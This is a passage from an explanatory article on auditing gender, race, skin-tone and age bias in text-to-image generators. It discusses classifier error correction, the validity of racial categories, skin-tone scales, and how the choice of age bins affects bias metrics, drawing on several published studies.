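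Correcting a count with error rates from a different kind of image can make it less accurate. Teo and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in celebrity photographs. On the generated images in the 2025 comparison, it correctly classified 90.2% of women and 97.5% of men. Some of the difference may come from how the two teams cropped the images and worded the labels. Suppose a generator produced equal numbers of women and men, and CLIP classified its images as accurately as those in the comparison. CLIP would count 46.4% women, and correcting that count with the celebrity figures would lower it to 45.1%, further from the true 50%.

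FairFace's accuracy also varies, because a classifier's accuracy depends partly on the images it is given. Lafargue and colleagues measured 97.2% on celebrity photographs and 94.5% on GAN faces, while *Embedding Arithmetic* reports 100% on its curated images.

A classifier's accuracy can also vary between prompts for the same generator. Suppose a classifier recognises every man and 95% of women overall, but only 75% of women surgeons, because surgical caps hide their hair. If 40% of the generated surgeons are women, the classifier will label only 30% as women. Correcting that figure with the overall accuracy gives 31.6%, which removes less than a fifth of the error. The correction also doesn't account for androgynous figures, whom viewers would not put in either group.

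#### Measuring accuracy on the audited images

The safest way to measure the classifier's accuracy is to have people label a random sample of the audit's images without seeing the prompts or the classifier's answers. The sample has to be fairly large. If Face++ correctly labelled 77 of 100 women, the margin of error on that accuracy would be about 8 percentage points. A measured share of 39.5% women could then correspond to a true share from 45% to 56%, even if everything else were known exactly. CLEAM's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because they treat the accuracies as known.

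Correcting a count also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by *a_f* + *a_m* − 1. An auditor who used Face++ on 100 images of doctors and measured 20% women would correct this to 24%, but the margin of error would grow from about 8 points to more than 10. With CLIP-Uncertain, the margin would almost triple. A classifier whose two accuracies add up to 100% is no better than guessing, so its counts can't be corrected.

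The corrected share can be negative. If Face++ labels 20 out of 20 firefighters as men, the formula gives −2.5% women, because it subtracts expected errors that did not occur. This would happen often, since all three generators in the 2025 comparison produced only one gender for 14 of the 40 professions. An auditor can report a negative share as 0%, with an upper limit that reflects the sample size.

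### Checking a classifier against the prompt

Hand-labelling is slow, so some researchers check the classifier's labels against the prompt instead. If the prompt was for a woman and the classifier labels the figure as a woman, they count the label as correct.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how reliably three classifiers label gender and race. They needed to know this because their method changes the apparent gender and race of each person in a group separately. They generated images with FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, using prompts in which everyone had the same gender and race, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only images with the right number of detectable faces, which left 1,832 faces. The gender label matched the prompt for 99.7% of faces with FairFace,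 99.9% with CLIP and 92.7% with DeepFace. Match rates for race were lower.

They describe the labels from the prompts as "known-correct", but a prompt specifies what the generator should draw, not what it drew. If the generator follows the prompt with probability *g* and the classifier is right with probability *a*, the two agree with probability:

g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)

Naik and Nushi found a 5% failure rate for DALL-E 2. At that rate, a perfect classifier would score 95%, and a classifier that made the same mistakes as the generator would score 100%.

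Agreement as high as 99.7% suggests that the generators usually followed the prompts, that FairFace classified the results correctly, and that most of DeepFace's mismatches were its own errors. But using that score to validate labels on other images is circular. Naming a gender in the prompt can lead the generator to draw the usual signs of that gender, such as long hair or a beard. An audit uses neutral prompts, which may produce figures whose gender is less obvious, and the classifier's accuracy on those is unknown.

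The test is also circular for CLIP in another way. Both generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, so CLIP influences how they depict "women" and is then used to classify the figures they produce. Its near-perfect score could partly reflect the use of the same associations in both steps.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also report that the three classifiers agreed closely, and treat this as an independent check. But classifiers can agree because the pictures are easy to classify, or because they learned the same conventions about how men and women look. Neither the prompt nor a second classifier can show what human viewers would see, especially in the less obvious pictures that neutral prompts produce.

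### Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels

Many classifiers calculate a probability before they choose a label. A figure with a 51% probability of being a woman and one with 99% both count as one woman, so counting labels discards the difference between them. An auditor can average the probabilities instead.

This works well if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the figures given a 40% probability of being a woman, 40% really are women. Suppose a classifier gives 60 surgeons with visible faces a probability of 10% each, and 40 masked surgeons a probability of 40% each. Counting labels gives no women at all, because no probability is above 50%. Averaging gives:

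(60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.22

If the probabilities are calibrated, 22% is the best estimate. Averaging helps most when many of the probabilities are far from both 0 and 100% and most of those fall on the same side of 50%. When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 100%, averaging gives almost the same answer as counting.

Raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. In the 2025 comparison, CLIP classified 95.5% of the clear images correctly, yet the CLIP-Prob filter discarded 81% of them, apparently mostly because their confidence scores were below 90%. If the face filter removed few of these, CLIP's average confidence was at most about 92%, which is too low for its accuracy. Averaging such scores would pull the result towards 50% and make a biased generator look more balanced.

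Calibration also depends on how common women are in the pictures. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of men and women and gives every fully masked surgeon a 50% probability of being a woman. This probability is calibrated if half of the masked surgeons are women. If a generator draws only 10% of them as women, the classifier's average is still 50%, and the audit misses the bias. An auditor therefore has to check calibration on images from the generator being tested, ideally for each occupation.

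The correction for counted labels copes better with a change in the share of women, because *a_f* and *a_m* stay the same as long as the women and men themselves look the same. An auditor can correct average probabilities in a similar way:

p = (average for all figures − average for men) / (average for women − average for men)

If women average a score of 0.80 and men 0.10 in a hand-labelled sample, and the average for the whole audit is 0.31, the estimated share of women is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. This version doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but the sample must resemble the audited images. For the fully masked surgeons, men and women would have the same average score, so the formula would divide by zero, and no other method of counting could recover the share of women from the classifier's scores.

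## Can race be read from a generated face?

To correct a classifier's errors, an auditor needs reliable human labels. Viewers agree on the gender of most generated figures but less often on their race. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, two researchers and a labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted 300 generated portraits into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and other. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between the two researchers and averaged 0.72 between the researchers and the model. For the Hispanic label alone, agreement among all three was only 0.46. Of the disagreements about Hispanic figures, 59% were over whether the person was white instead.

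The researchers write that race has "no possible ground truth", especially in generated images. Whether they are right depends on what race means.

### Four meanings of race

Researchers may use "race" to mean several things, including perceived race, skin tone, self-identified race and ancestry. Self-identified race is the category a person claims, for example on a census form, and ancestry is where a person's ancestors came from.

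A woman with one Black grandparent might call herself Black, look white to strangers and have the same skin tone as her Korean neighbour. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that race has several dimensions and that researchers should justify which one they use. The choice should fit the harm being studied. A landlord who turns away Black applicants reacts to perceived race, so a study of housing discrimination should record that. A study of an inherited disease needs ancestry, and a test of whether a medical sensor works on dark skin needs skin tone.

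A person in a generated image has no ancestry and has never reported a race. A prompt can supply a fictional background, as "a surgeon from Lagos" does, but with a neutral prompt the person has only a perceived race and a skin tone. Perceived race also fits the harm that most audits are about, because people who repeatedly see pictures of white doctors learn from how the doctors look. As with gender, the ground truth is then what viewers perceive, although viewers may disagree.

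Some researchers would rather avoid the usual categories. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, write that "there is nothing fair about racial categories", which they describe as unstable and unequal by definition. But they accept that systems that ignore race will reproduce existing inequality, so they propose having an algorithm find race-like groups in data on segregation. Hanna and colleagues think it would be "a grave error" to replace the existing categories with these groups. Their objection seems right, at least for pictures, because people who see a generated doctor may think of the doctor as Black or Asian, but they won't think of the doctor as a member of a group that an algorithm found.

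### How consistent are racial categories?

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested whether different teams apply the same racial categories in much the same way, as they would if race were plain to see. The study used four sets of labelled photographs from fairness research: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, so that each learned the rules its annotators had followed, and then compared how the four classifiers labelled the same faces.

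Each classifier did worse on the other datasets than on its own. The one trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels on new photographs from BFW, but an average of 72% on the other three datasets. The one trained on FairFace fell only from 86% to 81%. Agreement among the four classifiers varied by category. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white.

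The datasets might contain different kinds of faces, so Khan and Fu split each one into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. These classifiers mostly agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, although they were trained on far fewer faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow different rules. But the difference in agreement was small, between 3% and 9%, and some of it could come from similarities between photographs in the same dataset.

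They then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each of the regions linked to the four categories:

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement between the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

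Khan and Fu's explanation is that the categories encode stereotypes. The datasets may agree about who is Black because they contain a narrow range of Black faces. Most of the African diaspora in the United States has roots in West or Central Africa, so a dataset with many American photographs would include plenty of people who look Gambian and few who look Ethiopian. Khan and Fu's samples are small and hand-picked, so the exact scores could easily change, but the gaps within each region are large.

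High agreement about a racial label may therefore mean only that the faces are stereotypical. A generator that drew every Black person with West African features would be easy to audit. Its faces would be harder to label if it also drew Ethiopians, and a count by race would not measure the added diversity.

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) go further in a position paper, *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*. They object that the usual categories come from the US census, are little used in Europe and erase people of mixed race. They want researchers to drop the categories and record the traits that lead to discrimination in a given place, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language or nationality. Affected communities would help choose the traits.

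People in generated portraits have no spoken language or nationality, so an auditor who followed this advice would be left mainly with skin tone and facial features. These are worth measuring, but viewers don't experience them separately. If viewers see all the criminals in a set of pictures as Black, an audit that records only skin tone and nose shape may miss what makes the pictures harmful. The advice is a better reason to add measurements than to stop recording perceived race.

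### An audit that merged three racial groups

Nuria Oliver, one of the position paper's four authors, also worked on an audit that does use racial categories. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested four Western and four Chinese image generators with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", either alone or with one of six emotions added, such as "a sad person". They made 1,000 images with each generator for each of the seven versions of the prompt, 56,000 in all, and replaced any image in which software found no face. FairFace labelled gender, race and age, and other classifiers rated attractiveness.

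The generators differed greatly even without an emotion in the prompt:

| Generator | Developer | Labelled female | Labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | Black Forest Labs | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Proteus 0.3 | Independent developers | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stability AI | 17.2% | 13.9% |
| SANA 1.5 | NVIDIA | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Tencent | 82.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 12.7% | 20.1% |
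| Kolors | Kuaishou | 46.2% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | Wan-AI | 47.2% | 20.0% |
| World population target | | 49.7% | 16.9% |

Proteus, SANA and Kolors drew more than 80% of people as white, compared with about 11% in the world target. Hunyuan drew about 90% as Asian. The total variation distance from the racial target ranged from 0.23 to 0.81. Chinese prompts did not remove the Chinese generators' bias toward white faces, and increased it in three of the four. The share of women drawn by Kolors fell from 46.2% with the English prompt to 0.3% with the Chinese one.

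Across the eight generators, adding "disgusted" to the prompt raised the average share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4%, cut the Asian share from 26.3% to 2.1%, and raised the share of faces rated unattractive from 3.4% to 46%. Prompts with anger, disgust, fear or sadness all produced more men.

Wei and colleagues based the racial target mostly on geography, while FairFace classifies faces by appearance. They assigned Europe to "white", sub-Saharan Africa to "Black" and Latin America to "Others". A white Argentinian therefore counts as "Others" in the target, but FairFace would probably label their picture white. This mismatch can't explain the main result, because Latin America has only about 8% of the world's population. Even if every Latin American looked white, the white target would rise only to about 19%.

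#### Why "Others"?

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) has seven racial categories: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that many people regard Latino as an ethnicity, but they treat it as a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance". Wei and colleagues found that FairFace was much less accurate on real photographs of Latino and Indian people than on those of the other groups, so they merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into "Others" and the two Asian groups into "Asian", which left four categories.

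They then ran two studies to test whether the merger was reasonable. In the first, 19 people looked at 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six racial groups, and gave their first impression of each person's race. They could also answer "other". The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the race in the prompt. By this standard, the raters recognised 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian ones and 89% of the white ones. But they called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and called Latino faces Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino.

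The other study examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each picture. If two groups look different to the model, their embeddings should form separate clusters. Wei and colleagues measured the distance between the centres of two clusters and divided it by how spread out the clusters were:

separation = distance between centres / typical spread within the two groups

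The clusters for white, Black and Asian faces were separated by 5.96 to 7.02. Those for Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces were separated by only 0.11 to 0.48, so they largely overlapped.

#### Is the confusion in the faces or in the test?

Wei and colleagues conclude that the confusion is "a structural property of visual-only demographic inference" and not a fault of FairFace, but neither study can show this.

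The embeddings came from the part of FairFace that classifies race. If FairFace confuses Indian with Latino faces, its embeddings for them will overlap, so this test only shows the same confusion again. The researchers write that the confusion also appears in "independently trained feature extractors", but FairFace's is the only one they describe.

The human study doesn't rely on FairFace, but its results still depend on how well the generators followed the prompts. A rater who calls a face Middle Eastern when the prompt said "Latino" may be describing the image accurately. Wei and colleagues noticed that Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion drew Indian people who closely resembled the Latino ones. The raters also averaged only 15 minutes for 300 faces, or three seconds each. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and don't report where they came from. Viewers in Mumbai or Mexico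 City might recognize Indian or Latino faces much more accurately.

FairFace's trouble with real photographs is better evidence that these groups are hard to tell apart, because it shows that the generators are not the whole explanation. A stronger test would use real photographs, raters from several countries, and embeddings from a model trained without racial labels. It might well confirm the difficulty, since all three categories cover large and varied populations. A Latino person, for example, can have European, African or Indigenous ancestry, or any mixture of them.

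Some of the groups that Wei and colleagues kept are also not easy to recognise. When they requested white faces with particular emotions, FairFace labelled as white only 70% of the happy faces, 72% of the angry and 80% of the disgusted. Khan and Fu's classifiers also agreed least about white faces.

An audit doesn't have to merge the groups, even if the confusion is real. The researchers argue that no classifier can be validated without reliable human labels. This argument would be decisive if the audit aimed to recover a figure's true race, but a generated figure has none. If half of viewers see a figure as Latino and half as Middle Eastern, the auditor can report that split. The label "Others" describes perceived race less accurately, because no viewer perceives a figure as "Other".

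#### What the merger hides

"Others" is probably the largest group in the world target. White people make up about 11% of the target and Black people about 17%. East and Southeast Asia have just under 30% of the world's population, which leaves more than 40% for "Others". A generator could meet this target by drawing only Indians in the "Others" group and no Latino or Middle Eastern people.

The merger also obscured one of the audit's results. The share of "Others" fell by 9.9 percentage points when the prompt included "surprised" and rose by 4.7 points when it included "angry". Wei and colleagues decline to interpret these changes because they can't tell which of the three merged groups caused them. If generators add Middle Eastern men when a prompt includes "angry", an audit should find that stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias within "Others". They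 could have published FairFace's original labels alongside the merged ones, with a warning about their accuracy.

### Can skin tone replace race?

Skin tone seems to avoid these problems because software can measure it from the pixels. Nizam and Davis say they use it because it is directly observable in a picture, while racial categories depend on social context. Their system still includes racial categories in its prompts because employment statistics use them. They can therefore calculate how closely the pictures match a target for skin tone, but not for race.

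Auditors mostly use one of two skin-tone scales. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). It comes from dermatology, where it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and covers dark skin more evenly, but its neighbouring tones can be hard to tell apart. *A Proxy-Based Method* instead uses a continuous measure of lightness, L\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

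#### Lighting

Shadows and coloured light change the measured tone without changing how viewers see the person. Nizam and Davis use a common formula, the individual typology angle, which combines lightness with b\*, a measure of how yellow the colour is:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

A face with a lightness of 65 and a b\* of 18 has an angle of about 40°. If dimmer light lowers the lightness to 58, the angle falls to 24°, which moves the same face from the third of six groups to the fourth under the usual cut-offs. Earlier experiments cited by Balestri found that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift a person by more than one step on the Monk scale.

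An auditor could in principle directly measure the skin of a real person shown in a photograph, but a generated person has only coloured pixels. The best standard is again human perception, because viewers automatically allow for the effect of a sunset or a shadow on skin colour. Software that corrects for lighting is meant to imitate this adjustment.

#### Variation within racial groups

Kärkkäinen and Joo object to using skin colour as a substitute for race because it varies with lighting, varies widely within each group and is only one of the features people use to judge race. In their data, skin colour could not separate many of the groups. BiasPainter measures race by skin brightness, so an edit that turned a white woman into an equally pale Japanese woman would score 0.

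Racial counts miss differences in skin tone too. *A Proxy-Based Method* compared three generators with US census data, using prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname:

| Generator | Distance from census racial shares | Average lightness of people labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.31 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.31 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.45 | 31.5 |

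Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but drew the widest range of skin tones. Imagen was among the closest to the census, but the few Black people it drew had much lighter skin than those Stable Diffusion drew. An auditor would need the last column to check for colourism, which is prejudice against darker skin even within a racial group, and the racial counts to check whether Asian people appear at all.

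### The audit of Gemini and GPT

Balestri measured race and skin tone in the 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. DeepFace supplied the racial labels. To measure skin tone, the software first evened out the contrast and adjusted the colours, assuming that the brightest part of the background was white. It then selected the skin of the face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Finally, it grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest tone on the Fitzpatrick, Monk and 11-tone PERLA scales.

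By race, the two generators looked almost the same. By skin tone, they did not (the Fitzpatrick figures average the four prompts):

| | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Latino | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Labelled Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Labelled Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Fitzpatrick types I and II | 55% | 92% |
| Fitzpatrick type III | 30% | 8% |
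| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI | 15% | Under 1% |

For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's figures were type III or darker. Only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 figures were not labelled white, so at least 55% of the figures for that prompt were both labelled white and measured as type III or darker. An audit that counted only race would have missed this difference between the generators.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. Gemini drew mostly women, whose makeup may have darkened the measured tone. The lighting correction also fails if the brightest part of the background is itself yellow or blue, and Balestri checked it only by looking at the results.

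The results for dark skin are harder to believe. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's figures Black, but the software measured only about four of GPT's figures as type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the Black figures must have been measured as type III or lighter. Gemini had about 33 figures in the two darkest types, and DeepFace labelled none of them Black. Perceived race and skin tone can differ, but a mismatch this large suggests that the racial labels, the colour measurements or both are unreliable for darker figures. Having people label those 70 or so pictures would probably show where the error is. The main finding, that both generators draw mostly light-skinned people who look white, does not depend on these few images.

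### Why are race and gender treated differently?

Auditors often merge a racial group that is hard to recognise with others, as Wei and colleagues did, or switch to skin tone, as the BiasPainter researchers did. If they decide that non-binary people are hard to recognise, they usually leave them out, though Luo and colleagues left out Hispanic people as well. Annotators also tend to have more freedom when labelling race than gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a huge collection of web images, they could answer that a person's race was unclear.

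Wei and colleagues treat race and gender differently within the same audit. They say that better classifiers would not solve either problem, and that including non-binary people would require other methods, such as audits carried out with non-binary communities. Yet they tested whether people could distinguish six racial groups and report no similar test for androgynous figures. They count faces that look Indian as "Others" but classify androgynous faces as male or female.

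Group size partly explains why audits treat race and gender differently. An audit that dropped Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people would ignore more than 40% of its world target, whereas non-binary people are a small minority. That is a good reason to fix the racial categories first. But auditors usually justify having two genders by what a picture can show, and group size has no bearing on that.

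A better defence is that at least some viewers share an idea of what an Indian or Middle Eastern person looks like, while no particular appearance goes with being non-binary. This justifies omitting "non-binary" from a list of visual labels, but not omitting "androgynous".

Auditors can measure skin tone with ready-made scales, but no scale for gender presentation is as widely used. If raters scored figures from masculine to feminine, auditors could still report the whole distribution of scores, as audits of skin tone do. Auditors who use skin tone already accept that when they can't see an identity, they can measure a related visible trait and be clear about the difference.

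## Can age be read from a generated face, and what do wide age bins hide?

Age is easier to measure than race in one respect, because it is a number and an auditor can calculate the size of an error. If a viewer guesses that a 34-year-old is 37, the error is only three years. But auditors rarely report ages as numbers. Instead, they sort people into bins, which are age ranges such as 30 to 59, and count the people in each bin as they would count men and women. The same pictures can look perfectly balanced with three age bins and badly unbalanced with nine.

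### Apparent age

*Facial Age Estimation* (2025) explains that testers usually check age-estimation software on pictures of people whose true age they know. An auditor can't do this with generated people, because they have no date of birth. A prompt can specify an age, such as "a 45-year-old surgeon", but the generator may draw a surgeon who looks 30. The picture gives only an apparent age, and the best standard for that is the average guess of a group of viewers.

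Software that estimates true ages well can still misjudge how old a generated face looks to viewers. If farmers looked ten years older than they are, software that had learned their true ages would label a generated farmer about ten years younger than viewers would.

In their audit of eight generators, Wei and colleagues labelled age with FairFace. They merged its nine age bins (0–2, 3–9, 10–19, 20–29, 30–39, 40–49, 50–59, 60–69, and 70 or over) into five: 0–9, 10–19, 20–39, 40–59, and 60 or over. They then tested the labels on three collections of real photographs. FairFace's labels were correct for 86% of the people in FACES, a collection of adults, but for only 73% across all three collections, two of which include children and teenagers. Most of the wrong labels were in a neighbouring bin.

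For generated faces, Wei and colleagues compared FairFace's labels with the words in the prompt. They counted a label as correct if it put a "girl" or "boy" under 10, a "teenager" at 10 to 19, a "young" person at 20 to 39, a "middle-aged" one at 40 to 59 and an "old" one at 60 or over. The errors again stayed in neighbouring bins. Kolors, SANA and FLUX made "middle-aged" people look older than Qwen and Wan2.1 did, and teenagers and young adults were often impossible to tell apart. They attribute the errors to these ambiguous pictures, not to FairFace. They may be right, but their 19 human raters judged race, not age, so the study doesn't show which bins viewers would have chosen.

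*HoloFair*, the benchmark that reduces FairFace's categories, comes closer to the right standard. Its researchers labelled 518 generated images by hand and found that FairFace's age labels matched theirs for 93% of the images, and their own classifier's labels matched for 95%. Both figures are for only three age bins, which makes agreement easier.

### Tests on real faces

NIST, the US standards agency, runs an ongoing test of age-estimation software on photographs of real people. In 2014, the most accurate program was wrong by an average of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By 2024, the best program's average error on the same photographs was 3.08 years, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026).

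Newer programs have improved further. The lowest average error in the February 2026 results was 2.5 years, for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and the gaps between demographic groups were still shrinking in May. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the*, notes that no single program is best because the rankings change with the ages and groups tested and with the image resolution.

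The most detailed published results are older and come from *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Grother and colleagues, 2024), which tested six programs for NIST. Rijo reports that all six made larger errors for women than for men, in every age band and every set of photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 years, depending on the program and the photographs. Teenagers were harder still, and every program came within one year of the true age for fewer than 35% of the 13-year-olds, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026).

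The six programs also estimated the age of one person who had taken a self-portrait every day for ten years. Even the most consistent program's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years, and all six overestimated the person's age by about five years. Glasses raised the estimates of some programs and lowered those of others.

These tests compare estimates with true ages, so they don't show how well the software would match viewers' guesses about generated faces. But they do show roughly how precise an age label can be, and an auditor should not give much weight to a difference of two or three years. The software also makes larger errors for women, so it may cause some of the difference an auditor finds between men's and women's ages.

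### Three bins in HoloFair

*HoloFair* groups people as young (1 to 29), middle (30 to 59) or elderly (60 or over). The researchers also merged some of FairFace's racial categories, which they acknowledge may mask bias against Middle Eastern or Latino people. They explain that annotators agreed least about faces from these two groups and that classifiers were much less accurate on them. They give no such reason for merging ages.

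They score each attribute by its normalised entropy, or evenness. For *k* categories with shares p₁ to p_k, the score is:

h = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

An empty category adds nothing to the sum. The score is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if everyone is in one category.

With ordinary prompts for a person, the eight tested generators scored between 0.55 and 0.66 for age. These scores are fairly low, since a generator that put half its people in one bin, half in another and nobody in the third would score 0.63 (log 2 / log 3). The scores don't show which ages are missing, because the formula treats all bins alike. A generator that draws 80% elderly people gets the same score as one that draws 80% young people, if each splits the other 20% evenly between the remaining two bins.

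Some prompts made the ages much less varied. For "successful" people, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.13, which means about 97% of the people were in a single age bin.

### The same pictures in nine bins

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of people aged 20 to 29, 30 to 39 and 60 to 69. Each group falls into a different *HoloFair* bin, so the normalised entropy is 1 and the total variation distance from equal shares is 0.

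An auditor who uses FairFace's nine bins needs a target for each of them. One simple choice is to keep a third of the people in each wide bin and divide that third equally among the narrow bins inside it:

| Age | Wide bin | Generated share | Target share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Young | 0% | 8.3% | −8.3 |
| 3–9 | Young | 0% | 8.3% | −8.3 |
| 10–19 | Young | 0% | 8.3% | −8.3 |
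| 20–29 | Young | 33.3% | 8.3% | +25.0 |
| 30–39 | Middle | 33.3% | 11.1% | +22.2 |
| 40–49 | Middle | 0% | 11.1% | −11.1 |
| 50–59 | Middle | 0% | 11.1% | −11.1 |
| 60–69 | Elderly | 33.3% | 16.7% | +16.7 |
| 70 or over | Elderly | 0% | 16.7% | −16.7 |

The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.64. Normalised entropy falls from 1 to log 3 / log 9 = 0.5. The generator produces no children or teenagers, nobody in their forties or fifties and nobody over 69, but an auditor using the three wide bins would not detect these gaps.

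The position of the boundaries matters as well as the number of bins. Wei and colleagues also used three age bins for part of their analysis, but theirs were 0–39, 40–59, and 60 or over. In those bins, the same pictures would be 67% young, 0% middle-aged and 33% old, and the normalised entropy would be 0.58 instead of 1.

### Merging bins never increases total variation distance

Merging age bins can lower the total variation distance but can't raise it, as long as the auditor merges the target's bins in the same way.

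To prove this, let *d₁* and *d₂* be the differences between the generated and target shares in two bins. Before the merger, the two bins contribute |d₁| + |d₂| to the sum of differences. The merged bin has a difference of d₁ + d₂, so it contributes |d₁ + d₂|. For any two numbers:

|d₁ + d₂| ≤ |d₁| + |d₂|

The other bins contribute the same as before, so the total cannot rise. Merging two bins at a time can produce any coarser set, so the result holds for all coarser sets.

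Merging two age bins doesn't change the distance if the generator draws too many people in both, or too few in both. If it draws too many in one and too few in the other, merging reduces the distance by the smaller of the two differences. In the example, the 25-point excess of people in their twenties cancels the 25-point shortage of children and teenagers.

A distance measured with wide bins is therefore a minimum. If an auditor finds a distance of 0.30 with three bins, the distance for the same people would be at least 0.30 with nine. But an auditor who finds a distance of 0 with three bins can't tell from it how the ages are spread within each bin.

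Merging age bins can increase the distance from the target if the auditor sets a new target instead of merging the old one. Suppose that four age bins contain 25% of the people each, exactly as the target requires. If the auditor merges the last two, the generated shares and the merged target both become 25%, 25% and 50%, so the distance is still 0. But if the auditor sets a new target of one third for each bin, the distance rises to 0.17.

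### Normalised entropy can rise or fall

The target for normalised entropy is always equal shares, however many bins there are. Merging bins therefore changes the target, and the score can move either way:

| Shares before merging | Score | Shares after merging the last two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | ⅓, ⅔ | 0.92 |

In the first row, the generator seems to improve although no picture has changed. This happens because merging lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the score. With natural logarithms, the denominator falls from 1.10 to 0.69 in both rows, a drop of 37%. The numerator falls by 22% in the first row, so the score rises, and by 42% in the second, so the score falls.

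This also affects comparisons between attributes. *HoloFair* divides by log *k* to compare attributes with different numbers of categories. The division gives every attribute the same maximum, but it does not make lower scores equivalent. If one group makes up 80% of the people and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.72 with the benchmark's two gender categories, 0.58 with its three age categories and 0.48 with its five race categories. A generator can therefore score worse for race than for gender even if the largest group has the same share in both.

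### The case for wide bins

Wide bins reduce the number of labelling errors. If a classifier makes someone three years too old, the person moves into the next bin only if they are within three years of its boundary. For people whose ages are spread evenly across a bin, this gives a simple approximation:

share of people in the wrong bin ≈ average error / width of the bin

With an average error of 3.08 years, about 31% of people would be put in the wrong ten-year bin, but only about 10% in the wrong 30-year bin. This assumes that errors are equally large at every age and that the bin has a neighbour on both sides. A consistent error does more damage. If a classifier overestimated everyone's age by five years, it would put half of the people in each ten-year bin into the next bin up, compared with a sixth of those in a 30-year bin.

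Wei and colleagues write that age errors tend to average out in the totals. They do if neighbouring bins contain similar numbers of people, because about as many people move up as down. But suppose a generator draws 80 people aged 20 to 39 and eight aged 40 to 59, and the classifier moves 5% of each group across the boundary. On average, four people move up and 0.4 move down, so the older group appears to grow from 8 to 11.6. Such errors would make a generator look less biased towards young people than it is.

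Wide bins also contain more images, which makes the results less sensitive to chance. Even when a generator's underlying age distribution matches the target, a sample of its images will rarely match exactly. With 100 images and equal target shares, the total variation distance between the sample and the target would average about 0.06 with three bins and 0.11 with nine. The increase is only sampling noise, but an auditor could mistake it for a bias that the wide bins had hidden. With 1,000 images, the averages fall to about 0.02 and 0.04, so an auditor can use more bins.

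Neither advantage explains a distance as large as the 0.64 in the example. Wide bins are a reasonable choice for a small audit with an imprecise classifier, but the result then applies only to those bins.

### How old are generated people?

Wei and colleagues tested eight image generators with a neutral prompt. In six of them, more than 80% of the faces were in the 20–39 age bin, compared with about 30% of the world's population. The exceptions were FLUX, where 78.5% of the people were under 40, and SANA, which drew mostly teenagers. More than 60% of SANA's pictures showed white girls or young women labelled 10 to 19.

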